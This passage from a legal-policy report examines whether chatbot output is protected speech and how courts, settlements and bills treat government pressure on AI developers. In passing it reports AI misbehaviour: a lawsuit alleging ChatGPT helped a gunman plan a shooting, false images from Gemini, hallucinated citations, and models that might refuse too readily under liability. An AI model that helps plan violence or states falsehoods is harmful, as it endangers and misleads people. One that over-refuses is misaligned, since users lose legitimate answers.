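Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no one had yet presented evidence about how the company trained its model. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, complained of "only a cursory analysis" of the First Amendment. The company tried to appeal early, but Conway declined to send the question to the appeals court, according to the EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case. Other judges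 are free to disagree with her decision, which no appeals court reviewed because the parties settled in January 2026, as *The Listener's First Amendment* points out.

### Moody and the question it left open

Conway took her main doubt from a case about social media. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms moderate their users' posts. Texas barred them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority of five, in an opinion by Elena Kagan, also explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) concedes that the ruling did not strictly need this explanation, though the majority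 wrote it to guide the lower courts.

Kagan started from older cases in which a private party had combined other people's speech into its own product. Florida could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply, and Massachusetts could not force parade organisers to admit a group whose message they rejected. By contrast, a shopping mall had to let people hand out leaflets, and law schools had to let military recruiters hold interviews, because neither the mall nor the schools were expressing anything by hosting them.

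Kagan treated the platforms like a newspaper. They set standards for what they want to carry and build algorithms to apply them, some of which favour trustworthy content or demote content the platforms consider deceptive. Her examples of posts that platforms disfavour include those that discourage vaccination or make false claims of election fraud. Texas wanted a better balance of views, and Kagan replied that a state may not change private speech for that purpose. On this reasoning, a company that demotes a claim because it considers the claim false is exercising its own freedom of speech.

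In a footnote, Kagan excluded from her analysis feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online" and apply none of the platform's own standards. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* infers that at least five justices agreed to exclude such feeds, and argues that most decisions about what users see are made this way.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about algorithms. She wrote that if people decide to remove posts that take some position on a public-health issue, and use an algorithm to find and delete them, the First Amendment protects that choice. An algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like might be different. Barrett also imagined a platform that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to determine what is hateful. She asked, but did not answer, whether a human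 being has made an expressive choice in that case. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this last example.

Courts have since used Barrett's questions mainly in disputes over social media. Barthold complains that some judges treat her questions as conclusions, citing a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision and a North Carolina case against TikTok. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge in California again refused to block a law on children's feeds, ruling that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech.

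A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In response to a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has also sued the company, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to copy that suit whether or not it succeeds.

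### The developer's claim

If a chatbot's answer is protected, someone must hold the right. The argument that the developer holds it is that training a model is a form of editing. Barthold lists the choices involved: which text the model learns from, what post-training rewards, and which requests the model refuses. He cites Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system. The pictures were also historically false, so the correction was a small act of factuality training in response to public criticism.

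Courts had already accepted a similar argument from search engines. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal judge in Oklahoma treated Google's page rankings as opinions. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), New York writers who promoted democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu, accusing it of censoring their work from its US results on behalf of the Chinese government. Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Baidu, reasoning that a search engine makes editorial judgments when it selects and ranks results, much as a newspaper does. He ruled this way despite the censorship accusation, so the protection doesn't depend on whether the editing is fair or accurate. The comparison is weaker for chatbots, because a search engine points to pages that people wrote, while a chatbot may produce a sentence no one has written.

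A government accuracy rule would override several of a developer's decisions. It could replace the source the developer uses to judge what is true, such as the pediatricians' statement on vaccines and autism, with an official one. It could also set how readily the model guesses and how much doubt it expresses on disputed questions. The developer could sue in its own name because the rule would control how it trains its product.

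Foreign developers may have no such claim. Barrett pointed out that foreign corporations located abroad have no First Amendment rights, citing a 2020 decision that came after Baidu's victory. If Congress tried to correct a Chinese company's model, the company might have to rely on the rights of its American users.

### The user's claim

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that users' rights are the more important reason to protect AI output. People use models to learn things, which involves the right to receive speech, and to write things. Barthold supports the point about receiving speech with eight Supreme Court decisions from 1943 to 2017. Some give him only weak support. One is a plurality opinion of four justices, and another rests partly on privacy in the home.

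Two Supreme Court cases bear directly on accuracy rules. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The law violated the American reader's rights, regardless of whether the foreign publisher had any. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished him for stocking an obscene book even if he did not know what was in it. A bookseller facing that risk would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books he had not. A developer that had to pay for every false answer would likewise train its model to decline to answer too often.

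Users would lose most from a rule that stopped a model from explaining the best evidence for a minority view in medicine, or from contradicting an agency that had changed its position for political reasons. A user who sued would have to show that the government, not the developer's own preferences, caused the model to withhold the answer, which is hard to prove from outside the company. Under Conway's reasoning, the developer can make the argument for its users, and it can do so more easily because it knows why it changed the model.

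The main objection is that a right to receive speech applies only when there is speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that if neither the developer nor the model is speaking, the user is like someone who finds a meaningful shape in a rock, which the city can remove without violating anyone's freedom of speech. They accept that the First Amendment protects what a user does with the output, so someone who publishes a chatbot's essay is speaking, but they deny that this gives anyone a right to the chatbot.

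*Lamont* doesn't fully answer them. It shows that a reader can have a right when the sender may have none, but, as Barthold acknowledges, people had written the propaganda in that case. He replies that a text matters because of its effect on the reader, whatever its source. The EFF makes the narrower claim that chatbot output often reflects human expression, including the instructions of the user who asked for it. The ideas in a model's summary of the pediatricians' statement on vaccines are certainly human, but it is harder to say that of a hallucinated citation.

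### The model's own claim

Courts are unlikely to give chatbots rights of their own at present. Conway addressed the idea in a footnote, citing a 1983 decision about Blackie, whose owners exhibited him as a talking cat in Augusta, Georgia. The judges in that case refused to hear a claim about Blackie's freedom of speech because he was not a "person". Volokh, Lemley and Henderson don't claim rights for AI programs either.

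Factuality training can still suppress something in the model if it makes the model give an answer that conflicts with its internal signals about what is true. The result resembles a person professing something they don't believe. In the flag salute case, the Supreme Court barred schools from requiring students to do that. But the model isn't a legal person, so it can't sue. Even if it could, it would have a constitutional claim only if the government had ordered the training.

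### Does speech require intention?

The case against protection rests mostly on intention. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model produces text, no one with First Amendment rights is communicating anything. Atkinson and colleagues compare model output to scraps of cloth on a factory floor, which are not speech, even though the same cloth worn as a black armband to protest a war would be, because the wearer means something by it. They argue that developers do not intend any particular output, cannot predict it, and often disclaim it. Google, for instance, tells business customers that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views.

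Part of this argument is too demanding. Facebook doesn't know which posts its algorithm will demote tomorrow, yet *Moody* treats the demotion as Facebook's expression because it follows from standards people wrote. Kagan also said that protection for someone who compiles speech has never depended on whether the public attributes each item to the compiler, so Google's disclaimer shouldn't settle the matter. Barthold adds that Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. But Pollock meant to make that painting, and a person wrote each post on Facebook, whereas a developer that releases a general-purpose model may have neither written a given sentence nor wanted it written.

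Atkinson and colleagues also rely on weak or outdated claims about the technology. They write that models lack any notion of truth and are not trained to identify truthful information, but factuality training rewards models for doing so. For this claim they cite, among other works, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which found that large models can often judge whether their own answers are correct. They also say that developers cannot easily fix a model's answer to a particular question, although developers can do this by training the model on a list of approved answers.

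Their legal argument does not depend on those claims, because it concerns what people intended and not how capable the model is. But they concede that the more a developer directs a model towards a distinct output, the more likely it is that some protection applies, though a trivial filter would not be enough. They also set aside, as uncommon, the case of a developer who curates data or fine-tunes a model to make it do harm. Developers routinely use the same techniques for ordinary purposes, including accuracy, so the exception could cover a large share of the answers that governments care about.

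Barthold thinks a court should ask only whether the end product is expressive, as long as a person made a choice somewhere in the process, because judges have no good way to decide how much choice is enough. His rule would be simpler to apply, but it goes further than *Moody*. People also choose to build a feed that responds only to clicks, and five justices declined to say whether the First Amendment protects that feed.

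### What deliberate training changes

A court that took Barrett's questions seriously could compare training methods with the examples in *Moody*:

| What the developer does | What people at the company decided | Closest example in *Moody* |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a base model | Which text to train on | A feed with few standards of its own |
| Rewards "accurate" answers and lets another AI model judge accuracy | That answers should be accurate, but not what counts as accurate | Barrett's AI tool that decides which posts are hateful |
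| Rewards agreement with sources it has selected | Which sources to trust | An algorithm that favours trustworthy content |
| Writes the answers to particular questions and trains the model to give them | What the model should say | Barrett's algorithm that deletes posts taking a position on public health |

The developer's claim grows stronger towards the bottom of the table, so a company that has worked hard on factuality may have a better First Amendment case against a government accuracy rule than one that has done little. Suppose a developer reads the studies on vaccines and autism, concludes that they show no link, and trains its model to give that answer. If a state then orders the developer to change the answer to "the question is open", the state is overriding a conclusion that identifiable people reached and tried to express. A developer that let the training text determine the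 answer would find it harder to explain what the order had interfered with.

When a company writes the answers itself, using a fixed list is therefore the method that looks most like ordinary publishing, even though it is also the method that looks most like official orthodoxy when the government supplies them. Character Technologies was in a weaker position than the developer in the vaccine example because users could design their own characters and the company did not explain to the court what it had tried to express through them.

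This argument is untested, and it could be challenged in at least two ways. One is a stricter theory, cited by Atkinson and colleagues and proposed by Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy in the Stanford Law Review, under which speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. Few answers from a language model would pass that test, however carefully the developer trained it, because no one at the company knows the exact words beforehand. That result would be hard to reconcile with *Moody*, which protected decisions that algorithms make about millions of posts.

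A government could also describe a false answer as a product defect. Conway distinguished between an app's design and the ideas within it, and a hallucination can involve both, since a wrong drug dose is content but a scoring rule that never penalises guessing is a design choice. A plaintiff would try to make the case about the scoring rule. Barthold objects that books and films are products too, and that a court which treats a harmful message as a defect is still regulating the message. His objection is strongest when the alleged defect is a disputed claim. It is weaker when a company is accused of training a medical chatbot to guess, because a jury could fault that choice without taking a side on any contested question.

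Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid the editorial argument. A company that tells one court that a chatbot's answer is its own expression will find it harder to argue in a defamation suit that the machine produced the words and nobody at the company meant them. The two positions are compatible, since a newspaper can have editorial rights and still not be at fault for a particular error. But most developers have preferred to distance themselves from their models' output.

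### If output is not speech

If the courts eventually side with Salib and Atkinson, a rule requiring chatbots to give accurate drug doses would be much easier to defend, and so would a rule requiring them to give the government's answer on anything else. Barthold imagines a president who orders every model to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. The usual objection, that such an order is viewpoint discrimination, would not apply if a chatbot's output isn't speech.

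Opponents of protection would still place some limits on the government. Atkinson and colleagues think the rational basis test is too easy to satisfy, so they would apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny when a rule on AI output is likely to affect what people go on to say. That might stop the order about the election, but the safeguard is weak because the test is deliberately lenient and the government could claim to be protecting the public from misinformation.

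*Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983) offers a better safeguard. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used because, although ink is not speech, the tax singled out the press. A law that dictated a chatbot's answers about vaccines or elections would be open to a similar objection even if the answers were not speech, because its only purpose would be to influence what readers believe.

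## Missouri v. Biden: the line between encouraging and coercing

If a president ordered every chatbot to give the same answer, the order would be public and someone could challenge it in court. Officials can also pressure a company less visibly, by email. In 2021, federal officials pressed social media platforms to take down many posts about COVID-19 that the officials considered false. The lawsuit over that pressure, *Missouri v. Biden*, is the best guide so far to what could happen if officials did the same to AI developers. It lasted almost four years and ended in March 2026 without a final ruling on whether the officials had broken the law.

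### What the officials did

The platforms were removing posts they considered false long before the White House asked them to. According to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Facebook started demoting misleading claims about elections in 2016 and removing false health claims in 2018. By January 2020 it was deleting posts about supposed COVID-19 cures.

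White House staff got involved in early 2021, questioning Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, about their policies and pushing them to suppress particular content. Some of the messages were hostile. The director of digital strategy, annoyed that Facebook had left a post up, complained that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." Another official, who thought Facebook was hiding the extent of its vaccine misinformation, wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it." White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields websites from most liability for their users' posts.

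Other agencies were milder. The Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published an advisory urging platforms to redesign their algorithms and penalise repeat offenders. The CDC met with the platforms and flagged examples of posts it considered false, and the platforms often asked it to check claims. The FBI warned them about false voting information and a possible leak by Russia. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, forwarded other people's reports of false election posts, usually adding that it would neither reward nor punish a platform for its decision.

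Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022. Five people joined them that August: three doctors who had criticised pandemic policies, the owner of a news website, and health activist Jill Hines. On July 4, 2023, federal judge Terry Doughty of Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. The injunction barred several agencies from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech, so even a polite request could have violated it.

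The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, narrowed the order so that it barred only coercion and "significant encouragement". It found that White House officials, together with the Surgeon General's office, had probably done both, and so had the FBI. It thought the CDC and CISA had significantly encouraged the platforms but not coerced them.

### Why the Supreme Court reversed

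In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the injunction by six votes to three because none of the plaintiffs had standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. These plaintiffs wanted to stop future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to the actions of an official they had sued. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, required evidence that one of these officials had pressed a specific platform to censor a subject, and that the platform restricted a plaintiff's posts about it only after that.

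The evidence rarely matched up that well. Facebook had expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Platforms also told officials several times that a flagged post didn't break the rules. Barrett added that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. For example, he had cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the underlying emails were about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

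Hines had the best evidence. In April 2023, Facebook warned her for reposting content from Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom the White House had wanted removed from the platform two years earlier. But there was no evidence that officials had asked Facebook to act against people who reposted him. By the time she sued, the White House's contacts with platforms about COVID-19 had also mostly stopped.

The plaintiffs argued that they had a right to hear other people whom the platforms had silenced. The Court rejected this theory as "startlingly broad", because it would let any user sue over anyone else's censorship. It held that a listener can claim an injury only if they have a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. That requirement is a serious obstacle for chatbot users who want to rely on their right to receive information.

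Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. In the Supreme Court's *Murthy Dissent* (2024), he accepted that some of the posts were untrue and some may have been dangerous, but he wrote that valuable speech had been suppressed too, such as information about the origin of the virus. That example shows how a premature official consensus can do harm, but it also supports Barrett's point about causation, because Facebook's own policy already covered what it called conspiracy theories about the virus's origin.

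The majority did not decide how much pressure is too much. In a footnote, Barrett declined to say whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test.

### Coercion and significant encouragement

The law on informal threats starts with *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounted in the Supreme Court's opinion in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered harmful to young people. It reminded the distributor that the commission had a duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions, and a police officer visited to check on compliance. The commission had no power to punish anyone and claimed only to give advice. The distributor stopped circulating the listed publications, and the Court held that it had not done so voluntarily.

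*Vullo* concerned a subtler threat. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, she told executives at Lloyd's of London in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back that business. The Supreme Court had to assume at that stage of the case that the allegations were true, and it held unanimously that they described a First Amendment violation.

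The test is whether an official's conduct, seen in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" intended to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts usually consider four factors:

- the official's words and tone
- the official's regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

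No single factor is decisive, and Gorsuch warned judges to treat the list as no more than a guide. The threat need not be explicit. An offer to overlook violations in return for compliance can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute.

Everyone in the case conceded that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal. Sotomayor wrote that Vullo could enforce insurance law but could not use it to punish the NRA's advocacy. So officials who threaten a developer over its chatbot's answers can't defend themselves merely by showing that the company broke some other rule.

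Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that coercion alone doesn't violate the First Amendment, and that a court also has to ask how the coercion restricted someone's speech. The restriction is obvious if officials force a distributor to drop a book, but less so if they force an insurer to drop a customer. A demand to change a chatbot's answers would be much closer to the first example, if the answers are speech.

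The NRA won its First Amendment argument but lost its claim for damages against Vullo. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit reconsidered the case and held that she had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless the law had already clearly forbidden what they did. The court's reason, quoted in Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025), was a "markedly attenuated link" between valid enforcement against another company and the NRA's speech. In February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. An official who threatened a developer directly over a chatbot's answers would have trouble relying on that reason, but could argue that no court had clearly established that those answers were speech.

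*Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) addressed the separate question of when a private company's decision counts as the government's own. The Supreme Court found no state action in nursing homes' decisions to move Medicaid patients to cheaper care. But it accepted that the government is responsible for a private decision that it coerced, or encouraged so significantly that the law should treat the decision as the government's. In *Missouri v. Biden*, the Fifth Circuit took significant encouragement to mean that the government exercises "active, meaningful control" over the decision, either by becoming entangled in the company's decision-making or by being directly involved in carrying out the decision.

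Under the Fifth Circuit's reading, officials could violate the First Amendment without threatening anyone. This matters for factuality training because developers have good reasons to ask a health agency for reference material. The agency's experts may know more about drug doses, for example, than a developer does. A developer that copies a public CDC page is still making its own decision. But if it lets CDC staff write the answer key and approve changes to it, the Fifth Circuit might attribute the model's answers to the government. That risk would discourage some useful cooperation. The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the Fifth Circuit drew the line correctly.

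### What the consent decree requires

After the Supreme Court's ruling, the case returned to Doughty, who let the plaintiffs look for more evidence of standing. On his first day back in office, President Trump issued Executive Order 14149, which condemned the previous administration's pressure on platforms. Two of the doctors left the case after accepting jobs in the federal health bureaucracy they had sued. Kennedy, whose posts had got Hines into trouble, became head of the department that includes the CDC.

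On March 23, 2026, the parties signed a ten-year consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce as a court order. The copy on the Missouri attorney general's website lacks the judge's signature, but McFarland (2026) reported in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends*, for Cowboy State Daily, that Judge Doughty approved the agreement on March 25.

In paragraph 21 of the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, the parties agree that labelling speech "misinformation", "disinformation" or "malinformation" "does not render it constitutionally unprotected", and they cite Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez*. This is accurate but modest, because speech that is already unprotected, such as fraud, stays unprotected whatever officials call it.

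The injunction, in paragraph 23, bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening platforms with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove or demote protected speech, including by changing their algorithms. The agencies also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a platform's moderation decisions. The ban on threats exempts actions that the Constitution, a statute, a court order or a regulation authorises.

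Under paragraph 24, officials may still give platforms information, which the platforms can use as they wish. Officials may also call a post "inaccurate, wrong, or contrary to the Administration's views", as long as they don't attach a threat. The CDC could therefore tell Facebook that a post about vaccines and autism is wrong, whether a pediatrician or an activist wrote it.

Paragraphs 25 and 26 limit the injunction to the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. The plaintiffs here are Hines, the doctor Aaron Kheriaty, the website owner Jim Hoft, and officials or agencies of the two states acting in their official capacities. The injunction does not restrict what federal officials say to AI developers about training. Google owns YouTube, but a threat to Google over Gemini's answers would not breach the decree.

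The injunction's list of agencies is odd given the Fifth Circuit's findings. The court concluded that White House officials and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms, but the injunction names neither. It names the CDC and CISA and mostly forbids them to coerce, although the court thought they had not coerced anyone. The court had instead found that they significantly encouraged the platforms' decisions, which the injunction leaves out except for a ban on directing or vetoing those decisions.

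Enforcement is weak too. A plaintiff who suspects a breach must notify the agency and give it at least 15 business days to fix it. If the agency doesn't, the judge can only declare the offending statement void and order the agency to remove or retract it. That may not help much if a platform has already deleted the post.

### Victory or decoration?

Kheriaty declared victory in *Finally! A Win in Missouri v. Biden*. He conceded that the injunction was narrow but argued that others could use it as a precedent. He said the plaintiffs had settled partly because they feared losing on standing again. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office stressed that the state can now enforce the decree against the federal government. The Washington Post's editorial board praised the agreement as an example for future litigants, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

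McFarland reported that the Brownstone Institute, a group critical of pandemic restrictions, called the government's concessions "decorative". Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told her that the plaintiffs had won something, even if they owed it to Trump's election. He expected later plaintiffs to cite the decree, but said it is not binding precedent and would carry less persuasive weight than a decision in a contested case. He wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Agrees to Consent Decree in Missouri v. Biden* that the terms seemed to follow *Vullo*, though the ban on "economic" sanctions might go further. Volokh is on the advisory board of the group that represented two of the plaintiffs, which makes his caution about the decree's legal weight more credible.

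The sceptics have the better legal argument. *Vullo* already barred officials from threatening platforms over protected speech, and it applies to every official and every company. The agreement is more useful as a document to quote, because a future plaintiff can show that the federal government signed a statement that calling speech misinformation does not remove its protection, though the government admitted no wrongdoing. Mark Chenoweth, who runs the group that represented Kheriaty and Hines, celebrated the agreement by saying officials "have no role in deciding if speech is true or false", but paragraph 24 expressly lets them call posts inaccurate.

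### A bill that names AI developers

In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (S. 4749), which would make it unlawful for federal agencies and employees to coerce broadcasters, online platforms or providers of AI systems into changing content. It would not apply to state officials, such as the Missouri attorney general who wrote to chatbot makers about their answers.

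The bill defines "coerce" as taking a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threatening one, or implying that one is possible. Judges would consider tone, regulatory authority and any mention of adverse consequences, as they do now. They would also consider whether the message was private, whether the official said it had no legal force, whether it contained useful facts or helped the company comply with existing law, and whether it led the company to act against its own policies.

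For an AI system, a "content action" means adding, altering or removing information that the system generates or provides, or limiting a content provider's interaction with it. Threatening a developer to make it train its model on a new answer about vaccines would fit this definition, because the purpose is to alter what the model generates. The definition applies less clearly to general training methods. An official who demanded that a developer penalize errors more heavily in training could argue that the demand didn't concern any particular information, though it would probably make the model withhold some answers.

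The definition of "information" creates a bigger problem because the bill limits it to "lawful expression protected by the First Amendment". If the courts decide that a chatbot's output is not speech, much of the bill's protection for AI would disappear. Judge Conway declined to settle that question in the Character.AI case. Congress could avoid the problem by protecting lawful AI output whether or not it counts as speech.

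The bill would let people and companies sue for compensation, legal costs and court orders, but not punitive damages. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The federal government would normally pay any award against an employee, and an official could not claim immunity by saying they believed the speech was unprotected. The bill would fill a gap that remains after *Murthy* and *Vullo*. A federal statute already lets people sue state officials like Vullo for violating their constitutional rights, but no general equivalent covers federal officials.

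The sponsors also wanted to make it easier to get a case heard. In their summary of the bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats*, they object that current law makes judges ask whether the government's pressure worked instead of whether officials attempted it. Under the bill, an attempt would be enough, which Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, considers important because plaintiffs could win even if the company never changed anything.

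But the standing requirement comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot remove it. A developer that received a threat could probably show an injury, such as the cost of responding, but a user whose chatbot gave the same answer as before probably could not. The bill would help users more by giving them a chance to collect evidence. If the government moved to dismiss a case for lack of standing, the judge could allow 30 days to collect documents and testimony, and could extend that period once.

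Agencies would also have to log their communications with these companies about content, including messages about the policies that govern it, and submit them at least every 120 days. A public, searchable website would summarise each communication and identify every request to change content, including ordinary, lawful requests, with sensitive material redacted. The plaintiffs in *Missouri v. Biden* needed a court's permission to see comparable emails.

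The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on September 16, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Three Democrats joined the Republicans. To become law, the bill must still pass the full Senate and the House and be signed by the president. Civil liberties groups support it, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026), urged the Senate to pass it quickly. Masnick (2026), in *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning*, rejected many of the claims about Biden-era censorship that inspired the bill but called its text "not bad".

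Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the inclusion of AI. The bill has an exception for investigations and enforcement under existing federal law (the committee removed state law from it), but Cantwell pointed out that there are no federal AI standards to enforce. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee who is sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. Her amendment to remove the references to AI providers failed by 15 votes to 13, though Cruz promised to keep working with her on the issue.

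Her example is weaker than it sounds, because a request alone is not coercion. But "imply the possibility" of an unfavourable action is a broad phrase, and a company might read a threat into almost any request from an agency that regulates it. An official who discovered that a chatbot was recommending a lethal drug dose might hesitate to call the developer. The bill's factors on useful facts and disclaimers would help that official but don't guarantee protection. An explicit exception for warnings about imminent physical danger would be safer.

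The White House had asked Congress for something similar in March 2026. Its *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommends that Congress prevent the government from coercing AI providers to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also recommends giving Americans a way to seek redress when agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate the information those platforms provide.

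The phrase about agendas could leave a large loophole. Officials who want a different answer about vaccines will normally say they want an accurate one, and the CDC defended its revised autism page on that ground. A court would have to decide whether the agency's motive was scientific or ideological. Under the JAWBONE Act, it would only have to decide whether officials used coercion to change protected content.

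### The vaccine example in four forms

Suppose the CDC wants a developer to change its model's answer from "studies show no link between vaccines and autism" to "studies have not ruled out a link." The agency could start by publishing a fact sheet with its preferred wording. Nobody would have a legal claim, even if the developer adopted the fact sheet as its reference, because the government would be speaking for itself and the developer would be making its own choice. The JAWBONE Act would not create a claim either.

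A CDC official might then email the developer privately, say that the answer is out of date and ask for a change. Without a threat, this is lawful persuasion under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*. The official's position is stronger because the CDC has no general power to regulate AI developers. The request could become a problem under the Fifth Circuit's test if the agency went on to supervise the answer key. A developer that ignored the email would have no injury to sue over. A user who wanted to sue would have to discover the email and show that it had changed the model. The JAWBONE Act's public log would help users discover such emails.

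The legal position is hardest to predict when a request comes with a hint of regulation. If the email came from the health secretary's office and mentioned that the department was reviewing whether chatbots that discuss health need approval as medical devices, the developer would have reason to worry, because the department includes the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was blunter with broadcasters after a joke by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Calvert quotes him as saying "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Carr's agency licenses television stations, and Roll Call described his comments as a threat to the licences of those that aired Kimmel's show.

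A court would probably find coercion if the request and the hint arrived in the same message from an office with that kind of power. It would be less likely to if an official only discussed new legislation in an interview, since officials cannot change a statute on their own. The developer would have standing if it had changed its model or faced a credible risk of punishment. Users would have a better case than over a simple request, but they would still have to meet *Murthy*'s requirements for standing. They could ask the model the same question before and after the email, and a sudden reversal would be stronger evidence than anything Hines had. But the reversal would prove little if the developer already used the CDC's page as its answer key, because the model's answer would have changed anyway.

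An explicit threat is the easiest form of government pressure to judge. Assuming a chatbot's answer is speech, an official who tells the developer to change it or face an investigation violates the First Amendment, even if the evidence supports the change. The government could still enforce a valid law, for instance if the developer advertised its chatbot deceptively, but not to punish the developer for the answer.

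The developer would clearly have standing to challenge such a threat, but it might not want to. In *Vullo*, Sotomayor noted that intermediaries often care less about a message than the speaker does, so they are less likely to risk a regulator's anger. An AI developer may also want government contracts. A subscriber who asked about vaccines and got the altered answer would have a more specific complaint than someone who reads strangers' posts on Facebook. But the Court requires a listener to have a connection to a speaker, so the subscriber would have to persuade a judge that a chatbot's answer has a speaker.

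Medical organisations might also have a claim. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued, although the commission had threatened only the distributor. If officials forced developers to stop their models from quoting the American Academy of Pediatrics, the academy would be in a similar position to those publishers. Its claim would be weaker if officials only stopped the models from reaching the same conclusions as the academy.

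## Federal buying and research funding: paying for truthful AI

The First Amendment gives the government much more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. A health official who threatens to investigate a developer over its chatbot's answer on vaccines probably violates the amendment, but an official who buys a chatbot for federal clinics can probably write the preferred answer into the contract. Since July 2025, the government has used its freedom as a customer to demand truthful AI.

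### The order and the memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

Truth-seeking means a model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Ideological neutrality means a model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about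 them.

The truth-seeking principle resembles factuality and honesty training combined, but it requires a model to admit uncertainty only when the available evidence is incomplete or contradictory. This doesn't cover a model that doesn't know someone's birthday when reliable information about it exists. A wrong guess would break the duty to be truthful, but the order doesn't direct developers to train models to abstain in that situation. It also doesn't specify a reference for truth or an acceptable error rate.

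The neutrality principle is milder than its wording suggests, because a developer can comply by disclosing its judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model). Such a disclosure requirement is much easier to defend than a ban on slanted models.

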